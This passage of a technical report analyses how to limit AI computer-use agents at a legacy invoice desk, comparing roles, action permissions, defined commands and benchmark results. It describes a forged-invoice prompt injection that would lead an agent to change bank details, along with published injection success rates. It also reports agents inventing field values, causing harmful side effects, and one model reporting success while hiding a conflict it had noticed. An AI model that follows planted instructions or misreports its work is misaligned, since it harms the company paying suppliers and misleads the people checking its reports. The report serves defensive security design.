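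Gong and colleagues reply that completely correct policies are as unrealistic as software without bugs, and that developers should keep improving them. CSAgent logs refusals that users overrule and lets users report actions that it should have blocked. After one round of revision, CSAgent stopped all the remaining attacks in AgentBench and AndroidWorld. This result is less impressive if the revision drew on those same attacks, which the paper doesn't rule out. A company with one old program also has fewer users to report mistakes than the maker of a popular phone application.

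Zhou and colleagues tried a more technical remedy, training small models with feedback from software that checks a policy mathematically. The best model reached 48%. About a thousand training examples were enough for a model to solve nearly all new combinations of requirements for a single invented organisation with a fixed vocabulary of users and records. That looks promising for a large software vendor, but few owners of an old accounts program could produce a thousand verified examples.

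Software can apply a written rule the same way every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that this consistency doesn't make the rule correct. A model's draft of the rules for four commands is still a reasonable starting point if someone who knows the accounts program then looks for cases where the draft gives the wrong answer.

### Permissions for the invoice desk

In the invented example, the company's rules might look like this:

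| What the agent attempts | What the checker must confirm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a supplier | The search window is open | Allow |
| Attach a scan | The file is in the folder of scans, and the invoice is a draft | Allow |
| Save in the "New invoice" window | The invoice is a draft for the supplier the agent looked up | Allow |
| Yes in a dialog | The question is on a list of expected questions | Allow |
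| Type or save in the "Supplier details" window | Nothing, because the task never requires it | Refuse |
| Anything else | Nothing | Refuse |

When the forged invoice leads the agent to the supplier's record, the checker blocks the agent from entering the new account number. Blocking only the Save button might not be enough, because some old database programs save a record as soon as the user moves to the next one.

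If the accounts program has a suitable role that its server enforces, the company should use that first. The server can identify the field a request would change without relying on a position on the screen. A separate checker is most useful where no such role exists, or where a rule depends on information the program doesn't have, such as what the clerk asked for. A typed command that can only create drafts, if someone can build one, would also avoid the need to work out the field from a screen position.

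Permissions on actions also can't ensure that a permitted action is right. The agent may enter £5,400 as £4,500, or save a draft of an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. In both cases it has used the right window to enter an invoice for the right supplier, so the manager who approves the payment still has to catch the error.

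## The case for replacing the screen with a defined interface

A checker for clicks has to work out which field each click would change. The company with the invoice desk could avoid that problem by replacing the agent's access to the screen with a command such as `create_draft_invoice`, which accepts a supplier, a date, an amount and a scan. The agent supplies these values, and ordinary software creates the draft.

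An administrator can authorise this command with one rule. Before anything reaches the accounts program, the software can check that the supplier is on file and refer any request over £10,000 to a person. The log can record that the agent created a £540 draft for Harlow Paper, whereas a log of screen control may show only where the agent clicked. The command also means the same thing whatever windows are open, unlike a click.

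The forged invoice from the invented example might still mislead the agent, but the agent would have no command for changing bank details and no access to the application's windows. The company would not have to block every unwanted action, as it does when the agent uses the screen, because the agent could use only the commands the company had built.

### Ways to build the command

If the company has the program's source code, or the vendor still maintains the program, a programmer can add an API. The best kind runs the same code as the program's buttons, so the program's own checks still apply. Reflex sells a framework that creates such an API automatically from a program's event handlers, but it works only for programs built with Reflex, so it doesn't help with legacy Windows applications.

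A programmer can also connect to the program's data. A small piece of software might add a row to the database or put a file in a folder from which the accounts program imports invoices.

The third option is a fixed RPA script that the agent calls as a single tool. The script still clicks through the old windows, but its developer has chosen every click. Writing one requires neither the application's source code nor knowledge of its database, and many companies already have scripts they could use.

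### A script that fills a table

Microsoft's *Bridging the Gap* describes a cautious way to connect a legacy desktop application to a Copilot Studio agent. At set times, perhaps once a day, a cloud flow (an automated sequence in Microsoft's cloud) starts a desktop flow, Microsoft's name for an RPA script. The script reads the required data from the old program through UI Automation and stores it in a table in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. The agent answers questions from that table and never accesses the program.

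The model can reach only the table. It can choose what to look up and how to word the answer, but the script runs on a schedule and takes no input from the model. A malicious note in the data could still distort an answer, but it couldn't make the agent change a record in the old program. One drawback is that the data may be a day old. Microsoft recommends computer use for jobs that need current data or unplanned steps.

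The alternative, computer use, gives the model a lot of freedom. In the same post, Microsoft says the tool treats each instruction as a goal and tries every method available. An RPA script will normally stop if it can't find its window, but if the application isn't on the screen, the computer use tool will use Windows Search, browse the file system and look for the program file.

### Calling a script to enter an invoice

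The table only lets the agent read, and the invoice desk needs to write. Microsoft leaves the direct calling of scripts by agents to future posts, but its other documentation describes most of the parts. For one invoice, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the scan, chooses the invoice tool and supplies the values.
2. A cloud flow receives the values and checks them against the company's rules.
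3. The flow starts the script on a machine with the accounts program and passes it the values as Microsoft's input variables.
4. The script opens the "New invoice" window, fills in the fields, saves the draft and reads the new invoice number.
5. The script returns the number, and the flow reports it to the agent.

The model controls only the first step. It can't make the script open "Supplier details", because the script has no input for that. If the invoice's description contains an instruction, the script types the instruction into the description field as text. The flow should remove tabs and line breaks first, since in some old programs a typed tab moves the cursor to the next field and Enter saves the record.

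Some practical limits apply. Microsoft's *Create Copilot Studio workflows as tools* says the flow must respond within 100 seconds, and a slow program may take longer. Microsoft allows longer steps after the response, but the agent would then get its answer before the draft existed. Microsoft also says that agent flows, the kind built in Copilot Studio, can't currently call desktop flows, so the company would probably need a cloud flow from Power Automate. Turning on computer use for a machine breaks existing connections and removes the machine from the pool that runs scripts, so a company that wants both computer use and scripts should plan for two machines.

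Other vendors offer scripts to agents. Microsoft has announced an integration that lets developers embed automations from UiPath, an RPA company, in Copilot Studio. Blueprint's *Copilot Agent Integration* describes software that turns existing RPA automations into agent tools and uses generative AI to write descriptions of their inputs and outputs. A person should read those descriptions, because the model relies on them to choose a tool.

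### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. The agent picks a tool and supplies the values, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The company could write its invoice tool once and use it with any agent that supports MCP.

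MCP has an optional method for making callers sign in, but whoever runs the server must decide what each caller may do, for example that a trainee's agent may create drafts but not approve payments. Reflex's *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown* lists managing authentication and permissions among the separate jobs of building an MCP server.

MCP does not make a tool narrow, either. One widely used MCP server offers tools for typing, taking screenshots and running code in a web browser, which together give an agent control of the browser. AWS's desktops for agents also support MCP, according to Techzine's *AI agents get their own desktop in AWS*. Buyers of a product that supports MCP should therefore ask to see its list of tools.

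### Reflex's price for using the screen

The token figures InfoQ reported come from Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*. Reflex built an admin panel with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews, and tested two agents on it, both using the same Claude Sonnet model. One used the screen and the other called the API. Each had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept that customer's pending reviews and mark the latest open order as delivered.

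| Average per trial | Screen | API |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 |
| Input tokens | 550,976 | 12,151 |
| Output tokens | 37,962 | 934 |
| Time | 1,003 seconds | 20 seconds |

The screen agent failed at first, accepting only one of the four pending reviews because the other three were further down the page. It succeeded only after Reflex rewrote the task as 14 detailed instructions, while the API agent completed it with the original six sentences.

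Reflex gives no cost in dollars, and the "45x" is the ratio of input tokens. At GPT-6.1 Terra's price, the API would save about 54 cents on input per task. A company that enters hundreds of invoices a day would notice the saving, but at a firm that enters ten, the saving wouldn't pay for much programming.

Reflex has a commercial interest in the result because the plugin that creates the API is part of its enterprise product. Its notes for programmers, *Browser agent vs API agent benchmark*, are more cautious than its headline. In them, Reflex warns against generalizing from one task, with three trials for the screen agent and five for the API agent, and acknowledges that a person wrote the API agent's tools on top of the generated endpoints. Reflex also says that screen agents remain the right choice for legacy systems that a company can't modify. Its test measures the cost of using a screen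 but not the cost of building a command for an old Windows program.

### Comparisons from other researchers

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) reports a much larger test, with 729 tasks on three business platforms. It compared agents that used a web browser, agents that wrote their own code to call the platform's API, and agents that had a fixed list of MCP tools. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which makes one of the platforms, so they aren't neutral either, but they have no stake in Reflex's product. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

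| Model | Browser | Own code and API | Fixed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

The browser cost between two and eight times as much as the API, far below Reflex's figure of 45 times. Apart from Gemini's, the success rates were almost equal. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same model the same operations through a screen and an API, and found results within four points of each other, with the screen doing better in two of four tests. In *OpenComputer* (2026), screen agents completed more of 343 shared tasks than an agent with a command line, though the command-line agent was about twice as fast as the faster screen agent.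 *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports that adding a command line cut token use by at most about half on tasks that agents solved both ways. An API usually saves money, but a company shouldn't expect one to reduce mistakes.

The agents with fixed tools had the setup closest to the proposed invoice desk, and they did worst. Bechard and colleagues mostly blame the lists of tools. One agent told to order an iPad found the product but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket. With 83 narrow tools on ServiceNow, these agents completed at most 18.5% of tasks. On ERPNext, an accounting and business system, they completed more than half with only seven tools, but those seven could create, read, change or delete any type of record.

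The most useful tools were also the least restrictive, which is a problem for anyone who wants a safe general assistant. The invoice desk is an easier case because its four commands are known in advance. An invoice agent is meant to be unable to do unrelated things, such as order an iPad.

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed RPA script with a browser agent on the old web portal of a laboratory in Brazil. Both had to download the breast scan reports of 69 patients, in two rounds a week apart. The script decided correctly on 98.90% of the listed exams and the agent on 96.49%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost $0.030 per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost $0.187.

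The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although it had the same patients and instructions both times. The study used a small, cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, and the portal's layout never changed, so it couldn't test the agent's main advantage, which is adapting to layout changes. Both programs used the physician's own login, but they differed in security. The researchers put her credentials in the agent's prompt, whereas a script can keep a password where no model reads it.

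### How a wrapper can go wrong

The command and the software behind it are often called a wrapper, and someone has to pay to build it. Ashton Chew, an engineer at a start-up that trains AI agents, argues in HackerNoon's *The Screen Is the API* that most business software will never get proper MCP support because the cost is hard to justify. He points out that every installation has its own approval chains and custom tables. This is a strong objection to a universal connector for a product like SAP, the large business system he uses as his example, but a weaker one to four commands for one company's own installation.

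Scripts also break when a screen changes, and one that keeps running in the wrong window can do more damage than one that stops. In the Brazilian study, all five of the script's errors came from reading the wrong part of the page, a fault the researchers later corrected. Microsoft's 2026 release plan includes self-healing for desktop flows, which will reduce maintenance. But if software can rewrite the script, the developer's review no longer covers the version that runs. The company should approve each repair before the script handles real invoices again.

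A direct database connection can bypass checks in the program. When the clerk saves an invoice, the client may look for a duplicate number, calculate the tax and add an entry to the program's log. A command that writes straight to the database skips all of that, and the database accepts any row that satisfies its own rules. Settings can also be misleading. Bechard and colleagues' agents found that in ERPNext, a value of 1 for `so_required` allowed invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. An old, undocumented database may contain many such misleading settings. Reading from it is much safer than writing to it. For writing, the program's own import function is usually better, as long as it applies the same checks as the screen.

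The most serious risk is a powerful login behind a loosely defined command. Microsoft's *Desktop flows* lists a username and password as one way to connect to a script. If the company uses the accounts manager's login, the accounts program will let the script do everything the manager may do. That is tolerable if the script can only create drafts. But if a developer saves time by building `update_record`, which accepts any record, field and value, the forged invoice would work again, and faster, because the agent could change the bank details in one call. The wrapper would be a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. It needs a login with a narrow role, and it should check who is calling.

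### Tasks that still need the screen

Teams are unlikely to build a command for a job that comes up twice a year, and some jobs work better through a screen. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in a browser. Agents that tried this through the API received a success code, but the switch never took effect. Of 330 ServiceNow tasks, the API agent solved 55 that the browser agent didn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the API agent didn't.

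*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends using commands where their meaning and authorisation are adequate, falling back on the screen where necessary, and applying the same policy to both. The difficulty is deciding who chooses between them, because a model given the choice may use the screen for most actions. When Bechard and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 both a command line and a browser, 82% of its actions on ServiceNow used the browser, although its instructions favoured the command line for data.

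A developer can make the choice instead. A Microsoft preview feature adds computer use to an agent flow as a single step, so the steps before and after it stay fixed. That suits a regular job with one awkward screen, but the step still needs the same limits on accounts, applications and actions as any screen agent. For the invoice desk, it would be safer to leave out computer use and send the clerk any invoice that the command can't handle.

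## How often agents err or are misled, and which limits would stop the harm

The five views depend partly on different guesses about how often agents go wrong and where the harm happens. If agents seldom err and attackers seldom mislead them, the clerk's approval of each application may be enough. If most of the harm happens in other programs, publishing a single window is enough. But if the harm happens inside the accounts program, the company needs a narrower role, permissions on actions or a set of defined commands.

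### Errors without an attacker

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere described what they called blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, wrote 90 tasks for a Linux desktop, with 30 for each of three patterns:

- The instruction is harmless but the context isn't. For example, the user asks the agent to copy a text file into a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
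- The instruction leaves something out. The user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and the wrong one deletes every file.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

Across nine models, with another model judging the results, agents showed the bad intention in an average of 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. Some of that gap was due to incompetence. The small model Llama-3.2-11B showed the intention in 88.8% of tasks but carried it out in only 17.7%.

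These figures don't show how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. The second pattern still matters for the invoice desk, because agents made up missing details such as email addresses and transfer amounts. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test on business interfaces, agents also sometimes put a plausible value in a field that should have stayed empty, or "corrected" text they were supposed to copy. An agent might likewise supply a due date for an invoice that has none.

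*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) used more ordinary tasks. It added hazards to 40 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete, making 45 new versions with the same instructions. In one, the user wants to export a spreadsheet under its existing name, but a file with the exported name already exists. A careful agent would choose another name and keep the old file. Claude reached the user's goal in all 45 versions but caused a prohibited side effect in 17.

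A second model that reviewed each action beforehand made little difference. It made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Fifteen runs still ended unsafely. The reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had done best of the models tested at judging single actions.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, OS-Blind, with 300 tasks that all begin with a harmless request. In 141 of them, the agent causes the harm itself, such as by forwarding a document that contains passwords to an outsider. The other 159 involve dangerous websites, scam emails or misleading pop-ups, so an attacker is often present. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run was harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.0%, so the share of its individual runs that were harmful could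 be anywhere from 24% to 73%.

The most recent results come from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents combine facts from different screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page says the tub is at 40 °C, and Mei's record says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning about the booking. Each task also has a safe version, in which the same action would harm nobody, to show whether an agent avoids harm by judging well or by doing nothing.

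| Test | Tasks | Agent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind goal-directedness | 90 | Claude Opus 4 | 38.9% |
| OSGuard | 45 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% |
| OS-Blind | 300 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0% in at least one of three runs |
| SEAM | 450 in the main result | Open-weight and other general models, with reasoning | 17.5% to 51.9% |
| SEAM | 450 in the main result | GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | 3.6% |

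The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend, but the SEAM results suggest that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are more careful than their competitors. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all stayed at or below 3.6%. Some of that caution was inactivity. Three of the five configurations of these models finished only 24.2% to 65.5% of the safe twins, while GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort finished 83.6%.

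Zhou and colleagues also found that the harm rate for the general models fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% when the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence. A company that knows about a trap in its accounts program should therefore mention it in the agent's instructions and not rely on a note on the screen, though this does not help with traps that nobody has noticed yet.

Reading an agent's final report is much less reliable than checking its work. Agents in the SEAM tests opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of the runs that required it. In more than 80% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its reasoning but made the booking anyway, and it often reported success without mentioning the conflict.

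### Errors in business software

ERP-Bench, presented in *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026), is the closest of these tests to an accounts package. It has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a current business system that handles orders, stock and invoices. The agent has to create orders that satisfy rules about prices, suppliers and deadlines, and a program then checks the resulting records. The table shows how often agents met every rule.

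| Model | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Code and Odoo's API |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5% | 59.2% |

These tasks are much harder than copying an invoice, because the agent has to plan purchases and production as well as enter them. But some of the failures would be familiar to anyone who has used an old accounts program. Rana and Ivanov report that agents working from screenshots often couldn't tell whether a date picker or table cell had accepted a value, and that they saved partly edited orders.

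The table also gives some support to replacing the screen, since agents with an API did better than browser agents, especially with GPT-5.5. In the ServiceNow researchers' comparison, however, the two completed similar shares of tasks. The API agents in the table could write their own code and call any part of Odoo's API, so their results don't show how well four narrow commands would work. Agents can also make mistakes through an API. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which tests agents that use APIs instead of screens, lists acting on the wrong record as a possible error.

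Measuring how often agents err without an attacker would require running current agents on hundreds of routine tasks in an old Windows program and comparing the resulting records with the correct ones. A company can run a smaller test itself. If an agent enters 300 varied invoices on a test copy without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for similar invoices is probably below 1%, because when no errors occur, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of trials. That result would justify light supervision for mistakes a clerk can undo, but not access to bank details, where even one wrong change in a thousand invoices could cost more than the agent saves.

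### How often prompt injection succeeds

OS-Harm (2025) was an early test of several dangers on one desktop. *ORBIT* (2026) describes it as adding 150 tasks to OSWorld in three groups: harmful requests from the user, prompt injection, and harmful actions that nobody requested. Ding and colleagues report that six agents had an average harm rate 3.8 times as high on OS-Blind, a later test, as on OS-Harm. They attribute the difference to the harmless wording of OS-Blind's requests, since well-trained models often refuse openly malicious ones.

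Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) focused on injection in *RedTeamCUA*. They connected a Linux desktop to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, and put malicious text only where an ordinary user could write, such as in a forum comment. For example, the user might ask the agent to install a program by following advice on the forum, where a planted instruction would direct it to do something harmful first.

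The full test has 864 cases, which the researchers made by combining 9 ordinary tasks with 24 attacks and writing four versions of each pair. The versions varied in how detailed the user's request was and whether the attack used plain language or code. The agent started on the page with the planted text, so it couldn't pass by failing to reach that text. The researchers later ran 50 of the most dangerous cases from the beginning of the task, with newer models as well. Operator, in the table, is the product in which OpenAI first offered its Computer-Using Agent.

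| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, all 864 cases | Attacks that succeeded, 50 high-risk cases from the start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.9% | 50% |
| Operator, with every request for confirmation approved | 30.9% | 42% |
| Operator, with a careful person answering | 7.6% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 50% |

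The figures in the last column are high partly because the researchers chose the cases in which attacks had worked best. They also show that a more capable agent isn't automatically safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to reach the planted text or to finish carrying out its instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom had either problem, so more attacks succeeded. Opus 4.6 was just as capable but recognised the attack in 25 of the 50 cases and continued with the user's task.

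Operator's results are the best evidence in these tests for asking a person to confirm actions. Its attack success rate fell from 30.9% to 7.6% on the assumption that a person would refuse every confirmation request that appeared during the attack. That assumption is generous, because a tired clerk may approve some requests. Operator also asked about particular actions, not just about each application.

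Other defences helped less. The better of two products designed to detect injected instructions found only 30% of them in the high-risk cases. Telling the agent in its instructions to watch for attacks still left attack success rates near 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Operator without human checks. Attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was more specific, which is a good reason to tell an invoice agent exactly which fields to fill in.

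Attacks worked more often in the chat service than on the forum. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust direct messages more than public comments, and that sending data seems more natural in a chat. Forged invoices might give an attacker a similar advantage, because it is normal for a supplier to mention a change of bank details. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) has since added phishing emails to this kind of test, which is closer to how a forged invoice would arrive.

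The 2025 percentages are a poor guide to today's agents, because Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.6 and OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra held up well in the company's own tests. But even a large improvement might not be enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If each forged invoice has a 1% chance of misleading the agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

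An agent could safely have somewhat wider access if, in a test, skilled attackers who knew its defences tried many variations and still failed thousands of times. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks would be much weaker evidence, since developers can train a model to recognise the attacks on the list.

### Little evidence from Windows

Every test above with published results on a full desktop ran on Linux. OSGuard, OS-Blind, RedTeamCUA, SEAM and the blind goal-directedness study build on OSWorld and mostly use current programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Odoo is business software, but it runs in a browser and is still actively developed. None of these tests used a legacy Windows business application.

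*MobileWorldSafety* (2026) compares safety tests and lists one injection test on Windows, from 2025. That test had 24 tasks and hid its attacks in altered images, such as desktop wallpapers. An accounts department is unlikely to be attacked this way, because an attacker can send it a PDF instead.

One report, *Spike-Killer* (2026), describes an error on a real Windows PC. In response to an ordinary request to maintain the computer's performance, an AI system selected targets it shouldn't have touched. The report uses this single incident to design safeguards and does not estimate a general error rate from it.

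Agents could be more or less reliable on old Windows programs than in these tests. Cramped forms and unlabelled controls should cause more mistakes. But an invoice agent repeats one short task, and its owner can write instructions for the few screens it uses. The tests are good reason to expect both errors and successful attacks, but a company can't use them to predict how many.

### Where the harm happens

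Every attack in RedTeamCUA is designed to cross from one kind of software to another. The agent reads the planted text in a browser and then deletes files, stops a service or sends private data from the computer. An allow list would often not prevent this, because the user has asked the agent to install software or change settings. The agent often needs both the browser and a terminal for that, so both would be on the list.

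In OSGuard, the thing at risk is usually in a program the agent needs. At least six tasks open a second document in front of the right one, and both documents use the same kind of program. In SEAM, the agent causes the harm by pressing the final button on the booking site where it is supposed to work. A list of permitted websites could prevent more cases in OS-Blind. Up to 109 of its 300 tasks involve phishing pages, risky financial sites or illegal content, and the list could block many of these.

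The table sorts examples from the tests by the first limit that would have stopped them. The limits run from the agent's account, through its session and applications, to single actions. This sorting is this report's analysis, and the researchers didn't test their tasks under these limits.

| Harm in the test | Test | First limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting protected system files | RedTeamCUA | Account: no administrator rights |
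| Overwriting an existing file | OSGuard | Account: permission to add files to the folder but not change existing ones |
| Publishing a file of secret keys with a project | OSGuard | Account: no permission to read the keys |
| Editing another document that was open in front | OSGuard | Session: only the right document open |
| Entering a password on a fake sign-in page | OS-Blind | Application: a list that also names the permitted websites |
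| Clearing other sites from the browser history along with YouTube | OSGuard | Action: deletion only of the records the user named |
| Accepting a misleading pop-up | OS-Blind | Action: answers only to expected dialogs |
| Booking a hot tub for a client who should avoid it | SEAM | Action: a rule that compares the client's record with the session |
| Inventing a value for an empty field | *UI-CUBE* | None of the four |

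Account limits are simple, but they could prevent some of the most destructive attacks in RedTeamCUA. They can be set without knowing anything about an application's buttons or dialogs. They would also block some legitimate tasks, since installing software may require administrator rights. An invoice agent doesn't need those rights, so its owner can remove them without losing anything.

The limit on applications stops the fewest kinds of harm in the table, partly because researchers who want to test difficult errors tend to put them inside the program the agent needs. A company whose agent can reach online banking would still gain a lot by removing the browser.

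The hot tub example needs a much more complex rule than the others. A permission to "confirm bookings" would allow the harmful booking. To block it, a rule would have to look up the client's advice and compare the tub's temperature with the limit given there. SEAM contains 150 such combinations of facts, from allergies to expired consent, and no company could write a rule for every one that might arise in its own work.

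Published attacks on commercial products also suggest that narrowing an agent's access is not enough. Christodorescu and colleagues matched 11 real attacks on agents to the security principles they violated. At least four violated least privilege, but most of the 11 also involved data flowing somewhere it shouldn't have. For the invoice desk, that means controlling what the agent can open, which text can influence it, and where it can send information.

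To find out where most of the harm happens, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks and attacks under each limit, and record the remaining harm and the work completed. If limiting the agent to one application removed almost all the harm, few companies would need finer limits, but if much of it remained, as these examples suggest, the case for roles, action permissions and defined commands would be much stronger. CSAgent's and AC4A's own tests come closest to this, but they examined one kind of limit at a time and didn't use Windows.

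### The same limits at the invoice desk

Suppose the company in the invented example can create a role with only 6 commands: the 4 the agent needs, plus viewing a list of drafts and printing a draft. This role leaves the agent 2 unnecessary commands, compared with 5 in the role for temporary staff.

| What the company gives the agent | Other business programs in reach | Unneeded commands in accounts | Can a forged invoice change bank details? |
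|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's desktop and login | 4 | 21 | Yes |
| Its own account and session, with the clerk's role | Depends on what is installed and signed in | 21 | Yes |
| The accounts program alone, with the clerk's role | 0 | 21 | Yes |
| The accounts program alone, with the 6-command role | 0 | 2 | No, if the server enforces the role |
| The same, with correct permissions on each action | 0 | 0 | No |
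| Four defined commands and no screen | 0 | 0 | No |

Limiting the agent to one application removes its access to four programs but to none of the 21 commands it doesn't need. Restricting its role removes 19 of those commands, including the most important one. For this job, the company would gain more by spending an hour on the role than by running a long project to check individual clicks.

Permissions on actions remove the last two commands, which are harmless anyway. Their main advantage over a role is that, like defined commands, they can also check the record, for example by requiring the supplier to match the one on the scan.

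All these counts hold only if the limits work as intended. A mistake in the action rules could give the agent access to the command for bank details again.

Even with perfect limits, the agent can put wrong data in a permitted field. The company can catch many of these errors with long-standing accounting checks, such as comparing each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before a manager approves the payment.
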